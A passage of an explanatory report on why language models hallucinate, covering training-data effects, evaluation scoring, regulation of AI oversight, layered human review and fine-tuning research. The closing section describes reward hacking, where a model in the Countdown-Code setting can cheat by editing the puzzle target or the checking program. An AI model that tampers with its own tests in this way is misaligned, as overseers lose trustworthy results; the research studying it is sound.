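| T5-Small and T5-Large | little effect on hallucination | less hallucination | little effect |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | 8–10% less hallucination | more hallucination | little effect |

The 40% figure comes from the T5 models, but the GPT-2 models are closer in design to most of today's chatbots. A developer who copied the method that worked for T5 could therefore make a chatbot worse. All four models are also tiny by current standards. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start inserting the repeated facts where they don't belong.

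These results partly support the view that better data is the main remedy. The singleton rate depends on the training text, so developers can lower it by choosing sources that repeat important facts, such as several textbooks on the same drugs. Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models store more when facts recur more often also supports this approach. Removing duplicate documents, a routine filtering step, could do harm if it leaves a useful fact appearing only once.

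However, the improvement came from repetition, not from removing falsehoods, because every training statement in Miao and Kearns's experiments was already true. Developers also can't get around the theorem by copying every document twice, because Turing's estimate works only when the examples are independent. The singleton rate would drop to zero, but the model would get no more birthdays right than before. Deleting every rare fact would also lower the rate, but people would still ask about those facts.

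Cutting singletons may also reduce the number of correct discoveries a model makes. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. They scored the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models trained on data with more singletons made more correct discoveries. A model has to go beyond its training text to propose anything new, and some of those proposals will be false. If half of its plausible guesses are true, it will make, on average, one false statement for every discovery. That error rate might be acceptable in a materials laboratory, where somebody tests the result, but probably not in a pharmacy.

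### Whether errors are inevitable

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim, often made in headlines about this research, that hallucinations can never be eliminated. One of their headings is "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers what it can look up or compute, and otherwise replies "I don't know". Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said there was no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce hallucinations to zero.

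Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different argument. They treat a language model as any computer program that takes a prompt and returns an answer, and assume that each prompt has exactly one correct answer. Under their definition, a model hallucinates if it answers even one prompt incorrectly.

Their proof uses a table with a row for every model, at every stage of its training, and a column for every possible prompt. They define the correct answer to the first prompt as something other than the first model's reply, the correct answer to the second prompt as something other than the second model's reply, and so on down the diagonal. Whatever its architecture, training method or amount of training data, every model in the table is then wrong at least once, and a slightly different construction makes every model wrong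 on infinitely many prompts.

The proof is valid, but the "truth" in it is an artificial rule that Xu and colleagues build to contradict the models. The proof doesn't show that correct answers about drug doses or filing deadlines behave that way. Some natural problems, including certain questions in formal logic, are beyond what any program can compute, and a system that has to answer every time will get some of those answers wrong.

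The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the prompt has some other correct answer, so Kalai's cautious program can hallucinate without ever stating a falsehood. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects to this because many supposedly inevitable wrong answers disappear if the model admits ignorance. Xu and colleagues disagree with Kalai and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. They concede that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult outside sources.

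A model can be wrong on infinitely many prompts and still rarely make errors. For example, it could fail on every prompt longer than a billion characters, which is an infinite set, and no user would notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that the probability of error can be made as small as desired, given enough good data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long the prompts will be. They conclude that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

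Suzuki's result depends on having enough data, which developers may never have for some kinds of facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections, the share of items that appear only once stays about the same as the collection grows. When facts are distributed this way, a larger corpus also adds new facts that appear only once.

Abstention also has a mathematical limit. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers a program that may reply yes, no or "abstain" and must never give a wrong answer. In a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, any such program must abstain on some statements that can be proved or disproved. Imamura adds that this is a worst-case result for formal domains and gives no estimate of how often real models err. The limit doesn't apply in simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone.

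Kalai and colleagues have the stronger case on whether errors are inevitable, since a system that abstains whenever it is unsure need not state falsehoods. But their example, a searchable database with a calculator, is a very limited product that a law firm could have had decades ago. The firm bought a language model to answer questions that nobody had anticipated, and neither side has proved how low the error rate can go while the model still answers most of those questions.

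### Grading that rewards guessing

Models can abstain but often don't, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it names a date and no chance if it answers "I don't know". On average, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, however unsure the model is.

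*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, so an honest "I don't know" could easily score lower than a reply with errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the automatic graders that developers use in post-training, which tend to favor long, confident answers and miss subtle mistakes.

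OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row of the table shows their scores with one point deducted for each wrong answer.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
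| Score with one point off per error | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers and falls far behind once the penalty is applied. The other model still answers too often, since 26 of its 48 answers were wrong. With the penalty, a model that abstained on every question would score zero and beat both.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If a model has a probability c of being right, its average score for answering is c − (1−c) × t/(1−t). This is above zero only when c is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The table shows what happens when a model is 75% confident in its answer.

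| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.5 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the model gains 0.75 points on average from being right and loses 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 from being wrong, so it should abstain. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which appears to be a slip. With a penalty of 2, guessing would start to pay at 67% confidence.)

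Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the threshold, because otherwise the best strategy depends on an unstated penalty. They also want this scoring in the main tests that developers compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench. Separate hallucination tests already exist, but a developer gains little from doing well on them if the same caution lowers the model's score everywhere else.

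The scheme works only as well as the model can judge its own chances of being right. A model that is 95% sure but right only 75% of the time will answer at the 0.9 threshold and lose an average of 1.5 points per answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate their chances of being right. Penalties during training might correct this, but Kalai and colleagues didn't train any models to find out, and Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical". Their proof shows that guessing is the best strategy on these tests, but it doesn't measure how much of a finished model's guessing comes from the tests.

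It is unclear how widely developers have adopted such scoring. Some had begun to report more than accuracy by the time of the proposal. OpenAI published abstention and error rates for its GPT-5 models, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, reported calibration error alongside accuracy. Neither step deducts points for a confident mistake. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, which appeared two months after the proposal, still described the usual tests and leaderboards as penalizing abstention.

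Better scoring would also not prevent most rule-breaking. Kalai and colleagues judge a reply using only the question and the reply itself, and they acknowledge that some mistakes depend on context found in neither. A broker's chatbot that gave accurate but unlawful advice would therefore receive full marks.

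## The view that checks and accountable people must catch the errors

The broker's firm is better placed to catch that unlawful advice than the company that trained the model. The firm knows who the customer is, which regulator's rules apply and what its staff may recommend. Many regulators and professional bodies therefore accept that models will make mistakes. They ask the organization using a model to find the mistakes before these cause harm, and to make someone accountable for the result.

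Professions already treat people this way. Pharmacists check doctors' prescriptions, and banks often want a second signature on a large payment. The approach also suits regulators, who license lawyers, brokers and banks but often have little power over the companies that train models. The approach fails if the checks don't work, and the rules contain little about how well they must work.

### Accuracy and oversight under the EU's AI Act

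The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as deciding who is creditworthy, and Annex I lists products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A law firm's drafting assistant usually falls under neither annex.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires developers of high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and declare that level in the instructions for use, but it sets no figure. *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, ties the level to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so an error rate that is acceptable today could become unacceptable as competing systems improve. A hospital that reads "95% accurate" in the instructions will still have to find out which cases the developer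 included when calculating that percentage.

*Article 14* of the Commission's amended text covers human oversight. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Developers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the consequences of naming this bias in a law. This duty is to enable awareness, and a nurse who is aware of the bias can still miss a wrong dose.

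Article 14 requires a second reviewer only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Police and border work are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

The organization using the system has its own duties under *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

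None of these three articles applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the Annex III duties were due to begin. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for Annex I products.

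### Lawyers, brokers, banks and device makers in the United States

The American Bar Association is a voluntary association that writes model conduct rules for lawyers. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties, such as competence, confidentiality and honesty toward courts, to their use of generative AI. Before filing anything with a court, a lawyer must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors. For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer using AI to summarize a large set of contracts need not review them all if the tool's summaries were accurate in an earlier test on a smaller set.

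That last example allows for some error, and how much depends on the size of the test. If a lawyer checks 50 summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the lawyer would have to check about 300 summaries and find no mistakes. The lawyer also learns little from the test about how the tool handles a different kind of contract, or how it performs after its developer has changed the model.

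Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs or files a court paper to certify, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis. A court can punish a breach, and the lawyer's firm ordinarily shares responsibility. The rule long predates language models, and some judges have added orders requiring lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered such a rule but decided against it in 2024.

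US brokerage firms are in a similar position because their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), applies its rules regardless of the technology used. According to *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, its rules on supervision, communications and record-keeping all cover generative AI. A firm that uses AI for supervision must also consider how accurate and reliable that AI is. GRC Report's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk, & Market Integrity* notes that FINRA's report created no new rules but set the themes for its inspections. The following year's edition again asks firms to tighten their AI controls, as Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

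Bank regulators have long given detailed advice on models, but it no longer covers language models. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. It also warns that an accurate model can be very risky if a bank misuses it. But a footnote excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing. The agencies also say they won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

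One of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), partly filled the gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The title is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence in general. The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. The OCC notes that a simple rule-following program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

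Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework's two forms of human control. With a human "in the loop", someone approves each output before the bank uses it. With a human "on the loop", someone monitors the system and can step in. If a chatbot talks to thousands of customers at once, a bank could realistically only monitor it, so some bad answers would reach customers before anyone noticed. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and according to a footnote, the content has been "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human", who is not named.

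State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Makers of the riskiest devices must give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Makers of many others need only show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

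In 2016, Congress exempted some software from medical device law on terms that rely on a human check. The software must support a health professional's decisions, not advise patients directly, and it must not analyze medical images. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't need to rely mainly on the software. The exemption requires only that this review be possible, so busy doctors may not always do it.

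The table shows which of these documents bind anyone and what they ask for in place of a maximum error rate.

| Rule or guidance | Legal force | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 15 and 26 | binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | "appropriate" accuracy; effective oversight |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | advisory, though the state conduct rules it interprets are binding | review suited to the tool and task |
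| Federal Rule 11 | binding on people who sign or file court papers | reasonable inquiry |
| FINRA's supervision rule | binding on brokerage firms | a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance |
| Federal model-risk guidance | advisory, and excludes generative AI | performance thresholds that each bank sets |
| OCC framework | advisory | controls that match the consequences |
| US medical-device law | binding on device makers | evidence suited to the type of device |

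None of them sets a tolerated error rate for language models in general. Regulators can set such figures for narrower products. For example, the FDA requires rapid flu tests to detect at least 80% of the infections that a more sensitive laboratory test finds. This is possible because a flu test is used to answer only one question, and a laboratory can establish the right answer. Nobody has an equivalent reference for everything a lawyer might ask a chatbot.

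### The arithmetic of layered checks

Without an official figure, an organization has to work out how many errors its checks miss. Suppose a model writes 1,000 documents and 50 of them contain an error. An automatic checker catches 80% of the 50, which leaves 10. A human reviewer then reads the documents that passed and catches 60% of the remaining errors, which leaves 4. Together, the two checks reduce the share of documents with an uncaught error from 5% to 0.4%, although neither check is especially good.

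But the 60% has to be the reviewer's success rate on errors that the checker missed. If the reviewer finds only 20% of those, 8 bad documents remain instead of 4.

A test of the reviewer alone may not reveal the difference. Suppose a firm gives the reviewer all 50 bad documents before buying the checker, and the reviewer finds 30, or 60%. The number left after both checks depends on which 30 the reviewer finds, because the checker may catch many or few of the other 20.

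| How the reviewer's 30 finds are spread | Among the 40 the checker catches | Among the 10 it misses | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer is strong where the checker is weak | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| The two miss errors independently | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| The two tend to miss the same errors | 28 | 2 | 8 |
| Reviewer finds only what the checker finds | 30 | 0 | 10 |

The checker catches 80% of the errors and the reviewer 60% in every row, but the number that get past both ranges from 0 to 10. In the last row, the reviewer catches none of the errors the checker missed. The usual shortcut of multiplying the two miss rates (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 4 of the 50 errors) is right only in the second row. A correlation of only about 0.4 between the two sets of misses is enough to produce the result in the third row.

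Automatic checks and human reviewers can easily miss the same error, because a fluent, plausible mistake is hard for both to spot. If the model, the checker and the reviewer all use the same outdated guideline, a wrong dose will look right at every stage. The reviewer may also read less carefully when they know a document has passed the automatic check. The Federal Reserve's guidance similarly warns banks that several conventional models can fail at once if they share assumptions, data or methods.

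A third check doesn't solve this if it tends to miss the same errors. A second reviewer who independently caught 60% of the remaining errors would reduce 4 errors to 1.6 on average. One who missed errors for the same reasons as the first, and so caught only 20%, would reduce 8 to 6.4. Giving the second reviewer different information, such as the original medical record without the AI's summary, would probably help more. The EU rule on identifying people sensibly requires two separate confirmations, since a colleague who merely countersigns adds little.

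Review also takes more time per error found as the earlier check improves. If the checker raises no false alarms, the reviewer must read 960 documents, of which 10 contain an error. At ten minutes each, that takes 160 hours. A reviewer who finds 6 errors spends about 27 hours on each one, and a reviewer who finds 2 spends 80. A manager who sees these figures will be tempted to cut the reading time, which would probably lower the catch rate further. The OCC's principle suggests a better way to save time, which is to slowly read the documents that could do the most damage and sample the rest.

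This view affects how to judge the other two, because the benefit of better data or training depends on which errors it removes. Suppose, in the same example, that it halves the model's errors from 50 to 25. If the errors removed are typical ones, the number left after review also halves. But if they are all errors the checker would have caught anyway, the same 10 still reach the reviewer and the final count doesn't change. A developer could therefore report half as many errors while a hospital with a good checker saw no benefit.

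### Whether oversight protects the public or the system

The best-known objection comes from Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are largely unable to do what these policies expect of them. Experiments can measure how well reviewers of AI-written text perform, but Green's argument goes beyond their catch rate.

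Green argues that if reviewers can't do the job, requiring them makes things worse, because it legitimizes tools that an agency should not have adopted. An official can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and so can the company that sold it. When something goes wrong, the reviewer gets the blame, despite usually having neither chosen the tool nor set the workload. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

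Some people working on AI governance share the worry. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a complaint that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". The exemption from US device law is open to the same criticism, since it frees software from FDA scrutiny partly because a doctor can review the software's recommendations.

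Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. It could adopt the tool only after the public had reviewed that case.

Green's evidence applies only partly to language models. Many of the algorithms in the debate over government use predict things an official can't look up, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. But a lawyer checking a language model's output can look up whether a court decision exists. So the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is weaker for citations and quotations than for judgments, such as whether a summary leaves out something important.

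The point about blame is easier to apply. A partner at a law firm who chooses an AI tool, decides how much time to spend checking it and signs the brief can fairly be held responsible for the result. It is less fair to blame a junior employee who has 960 documents to approve by Friday. The rules partly reflect this difference. Article 26 requires that overseers have support and authority, and the bar association's opinion makes managing lawyers responsible for setting policies and training staff.

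However, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires an organization to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. A company could do this by planting known errors among ordinary documents and counting how many the reviewers find. The planted errors would have to resemble the ones that slip past the automatic checker. If they were easier to spot, the company would measure something like the 60% in the example instead of the figure it needs, which is the 20%.

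### Using approved or quoted text

Another objection is that some text is too important for a model to generate. People can write and approve it once, and the system can repeat it word for word. The mental-health chatbot Woebot worked much like this for years, with staff writing the replies and software choosing which to send.

Suppose a hospital approves 200 passages on common drugs. A language model reads each question and picks a passage, and ordinary software displays that passage unchanged. The model can still pick the wrong passage, but it can't alter a dose. If an expert needs an hour to approve each passage, the work takes 200 hours, plus time for updates. If the model instead wrote 10,000 new answers a month, reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 833 hours every month.

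Fixed text, such as a paragraph about a fund, also suits rules that require advance approval, because a supervisor can't approve a reply that a model hasn't yet written. FINRA generally requires a qualified supervisor to approve material for more than 25 retail investors before a firm uses it.

Direct quotation offers some of the same protection with a wider choice of text. The model selects a passage from a statute, a medical guideline or a trial transcript, and software compares the quotation with the original character by character. Software can't check a paraphrase this exactly. Comparing the quotations in the New Mexico murder appeal with the trial transcript would have flagged the invented ones.

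An exact quotation can still mislead. It may come from a dissenting opinion or a repealed law, or stop just before an exception. Approved text also goes out of date, and everyone who receives an outdated passage gets the same error. Fixed wording also doesn't prevent a broker's chatbot from sending an approved recommendation to a customer for whom it is unsuitable.

The larger drawback is limited coverage. A system restricted to 200 passages must pass any question they don't cover to a person or leave it unanswered, much like the question-and-answer database that Kalai and colleagues describe. An organization can reduce this problem by fixing only the words with legal or clinical consequences, such as doses, deadlines and risk warnings, and letting the model write the rest. Reviewers then have less to check, but they still have to read the generated sentences around the fixed text, because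 a correct dose is dangerous in an answer about the wrong patient.

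## What models trained on clean or filtered data still get wrong

How much checking an organization needs depends partly on how many errors better data can prevent. The filtering experiments on weapons and medicine couldn't measure that because they removed whole subjects. A more direct test is to train a model on text with no false statements and count its mistakes.

### Facts from a database

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), Hron, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models only on short strings made from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. They then gave each model a subject and a relation, and counted its answer as a hallucination if the training data didn't list that object for that pair. For facts the models had seen, the training data always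 contained the right answer word for word and never gave a wrong answer for the same subject and relation.

The smallest dataset contained more than six million facts, and the largest model had 1.6 billion parameters. Even after the longest training, that model gave a wrong answer about 5% of the time on facts it had seen. The rate fell to about 1.5% at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random according to its probabilities. So the random draw caused roughly 70% of the errors, and the rest occurred because the most probable token was wrong.

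A temperature of zero has a drawback when a question has several right answers. If users repeatedly ask for an author of a paper, the model keeps giving the same name and leaves out the others. Hron and colleagues warn that an easy way to hallucinate less is to make fewer claims.

Every model erred at least half the time on facts missing from the training data. This fits the theorems about arbitrary facts, such as the tracks on an album, especially since the training data contained no examples of "I don't know".

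The models needed at least 20 passes through the data to get the error rate down to even 5%, while developers usually make one or a few passes through web text. The best models were also about ten times larger than the standard recipe recommends for that amount of data. For a given model size and number of passes, adding more true facts raised the error rate because the model had more to memorize. These results show that a model can misstate a fact that appeared correctly in its training data dozens of times. The 5% isn't an estimate for a commercial chatbot, because ordinary text repeats important facts in different words, which probably makes them easier to learn.

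Hron and colleagues also trained detectors, copies of each model adapted to judge whether a completed fact was false. Simple accuracy is a misleading measure of these detectors because, if a model errs 5% of the time, a detector that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. The researchers therefore used a measure that combines precision, the share of warnings that are right, with recall, the share of errors that are flagged. On this measure, the detectors did worst with the largest models, which made the fewest errors.

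Part of that decline occurs because a detector's precision falls as errors become rarer, although the paper describes its measure as independent of how common errors are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false statements and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. If 500 of 1,000 statements are false, it flags 400 false ones and 10 true ones, so 98% of its warnings are right. If only 50 are false, it flags 40 false ones and 19 true ones, so 68% of its warnings are right. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether a larger model's errors are individually harder to recognize. Either way, a larger share of the warnings a reviewer sees would be false alarms.

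### Text written from Wikipedia

*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a dataset that tightly controls the facts but presents them as questions and answers, which are closer to how people use chatbots than database entries are. The French company Pleias and its academic partners started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most of which Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. One model wrote questions about passages from the articles, and another used each passage to write reasoning and an answer. This produced almost 80 billion tokens. The researchers trained several small models on SYNTH alone, without a separate post-training stage.

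They then asked each model what it knew about 500 of the source subjects. Another model split the replies into single claims and compared each with the subject's Wikipedia article. For the model with 600 million parameters, the articles supported 42% of the claims, contradicted 11% and didn't settle the other 47%. The articles supported 79.3% of the claims they could settle (the model's precision), so about one in five of those claims was false, although the model had trained on text written from the same articles.

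This was still a good result for such a small model. Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on over 200 times as many tokens, reached 65.7%. Some of the remaining false claims may have been in SYNTH itself, because a model that writes from a passage can misstate it. A model also did the grading, and it will have made some mistakes.

The researchers next asked SYNTH's largest model about 600 subjects outside its source articles. They compared it with OLMoE, which was trained on web text and uses about as many parameters per token. The precision figures cover only the questions each model tried to answer.

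| | SYNTH's largest model | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained on SYNTH's source subjects | 20% | 1% |
| Abstained on other subjects | 67% | 7% |
| Precision on SYNTH's source subjects | 82% | 83% |
| Precision on other subjects | 62% | 81% |
| Supported claims about other subjects | 960 | 10,581 |
| Contradicted claims about other subjects | 596 | 2,459 |

On the unfamiliar subjects, the SYNTH model made about a quarter as many false claims as OLMoE but only an eleventh as many true ones. An organization that wants as few false statements as possible might prefer the SYNTH model, but someone reading an answer would be better off with OLMoE, because a larger share of its claims were true. OLMoE did have one advantage in this comparison, since web text covers many of the subjects that were new to the SYNTH model.

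The abstentions came from the design of the data. One in five of SYNTH's factual questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, and the researchers included these because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything. This supports putting effort into data, although the researchers added examples of a behavior instead of removing bad text. The examples didn't fully work, since 38% of the model's checkable claims were false when it did answer questions about unfamiliar subjects.

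### How true training examples can cause errors

Developers often teach a pretrained model about a company's products or a new body of law by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Earlier research found that fine-tuning on correct but unfamiliar facts makes models answer other questions wrongly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question the model previously answered correctly.

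The researchers first asked a model each question many times, varying the example questions in the prompt. They kept the facts it always got right and those it never got right. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on those facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When they fine-tuned it only on facts it already knew, accuracy stayed at about 96%. All the training facts were true in both cases, so filtering out falsehoods would have changed nothing.

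Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might have learned to answer whether or not it knows, it might have run out of capacity, or the new facts might have interfered with old facts stored in a similar way. To test these, the researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers. The table gives the results for 10,000 invented places of each type. Similarity compares the model's internal representations of the invented places and real cities, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

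| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name with two parts replaced by random characters | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic name with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Training on a million invented places lowered the model's score by 39 points when the places had realistic names and by at most 4 when they had random identifiers. Learning that the invented Bergadena is in Greece seems to push the model's answer for Milan toward Greece too. This is a more likely explanation than the model having learned to answer everything or run out of room, because in either case the type of name should have made little difference. The researchers didn't test the names of medicines, which are often alike, but if the same thing happens with them, teaching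 a model about new drugs could damage what it knows about old ones.

Their remedy is self-distillation. They train the model briefly on familiar facts, save a frozen copy, and continue training on all the facts while penalizing the model for drifting away from the copy's probabilities:

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × divergence from the frozen copy

With λ, the weight on the penalty, set to 1, accuracy on the known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. Penalizing changes to the model's parameters instead of its output probabilities didn't have the same benefit. A developer who wants to teach only a format can update just the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. A model trained this way learned about 1% of the new facts but kept nearly all the old ones.

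On Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, changing the training method to self-distillation without changing the data reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and didn't reason at length before answering, so the result may not apply to other models.

Models that do reason at length can pick up errors in another way. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score usually depends only on the final answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) examines what happens to false statements in reasoning that leads to a correct answer. In one example, a model considers whether Mount Everest is in Arizona, rejects the idea, and answers the question correctly. Training then reinforces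 the whole passage, including the rejected idea.

Researchers trained six open models on questions about general knowledge or about a set of stories and articles. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in their reasoning contained a false claim, depending on the model. The researchers took false claims from reasoning that had earned a reward, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and tracked how often the model chose the false claim before and after the reward. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. It rose by 0.17 points for false claims from questions the models hadn't trained on.

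On general-knowledge questions, models remembered the claims they had retracted about as well as the ones they hadn't. They also became less likely to abstain on the subject of a false claim they had been rewarded for. The experiment had models choose claims from a list, so it doesn't measure how often they would volunteer false ones to users in conversation. But verifying every question and answer in the training set wouldn't prevent the problem, because the model itself writes the false text during training.

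### Specialized medical models

Models trained on medical text can hallucinate more than general models. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones. The median rate of hallucination-free answers was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical models.

The general group included large commercial models, while the medical models were mostly much smaller, so that result doesn't show that medical text made the models worse. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong et al., 2024) made a fairer comparison by testing each medical model against the general model it was built from. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models did better in 12.1% of comparisons and worse in 38.2%. In the rest, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. These tests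 measured accuracy on medical questions, not hallucination in free text.

The models in both studies are old, so their scores are a poor guide to current products. The results fit Kaplan and colleagues' finding that learning new facts can damage knowledge of old ones, although neither study tested that explanation.

Specialized training can help a model that starts out knowing little about the subject. The developers of SYNTH further trained their 600-million-parameter model on text written from telecommunications standards and related Wikipedia articles. Its accuracy on a telecommunications test rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. When it described the standards in its own words, the share of claims that the source supported rose from 21.5% to 38.8%. The source still didn't support the other 61.2%, so an engineer would have to check the answers before using them.

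### Cheating after filtering

A model can also behave badly after filtering, and early research on this focused on toxic language. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 and similar models the openings of sentences from the web, and the models sometimes continued even harmless ones with abuse. Further training on nontoxic text reduced this but didn't end it. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind filtered toxic text out of the training data. Automatic toxicity scores fell, but the models became worse at handling text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. Human raters also often disagreed with the software about which of the remaining outputs were toxic. These models are obsolete, and researchers have since run clearer experiments on another kind of misconduct.

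Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task, for example by tampering with the test. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simple setting for measuring it. A model must combine a list of numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit two files, one with the puzzle and one with the program that checks the answer, so it can cheat by changing the target or making the program accept anything. Because the puzzle is arithmetic, the researchers can always tell whether the model solved it or cheated.

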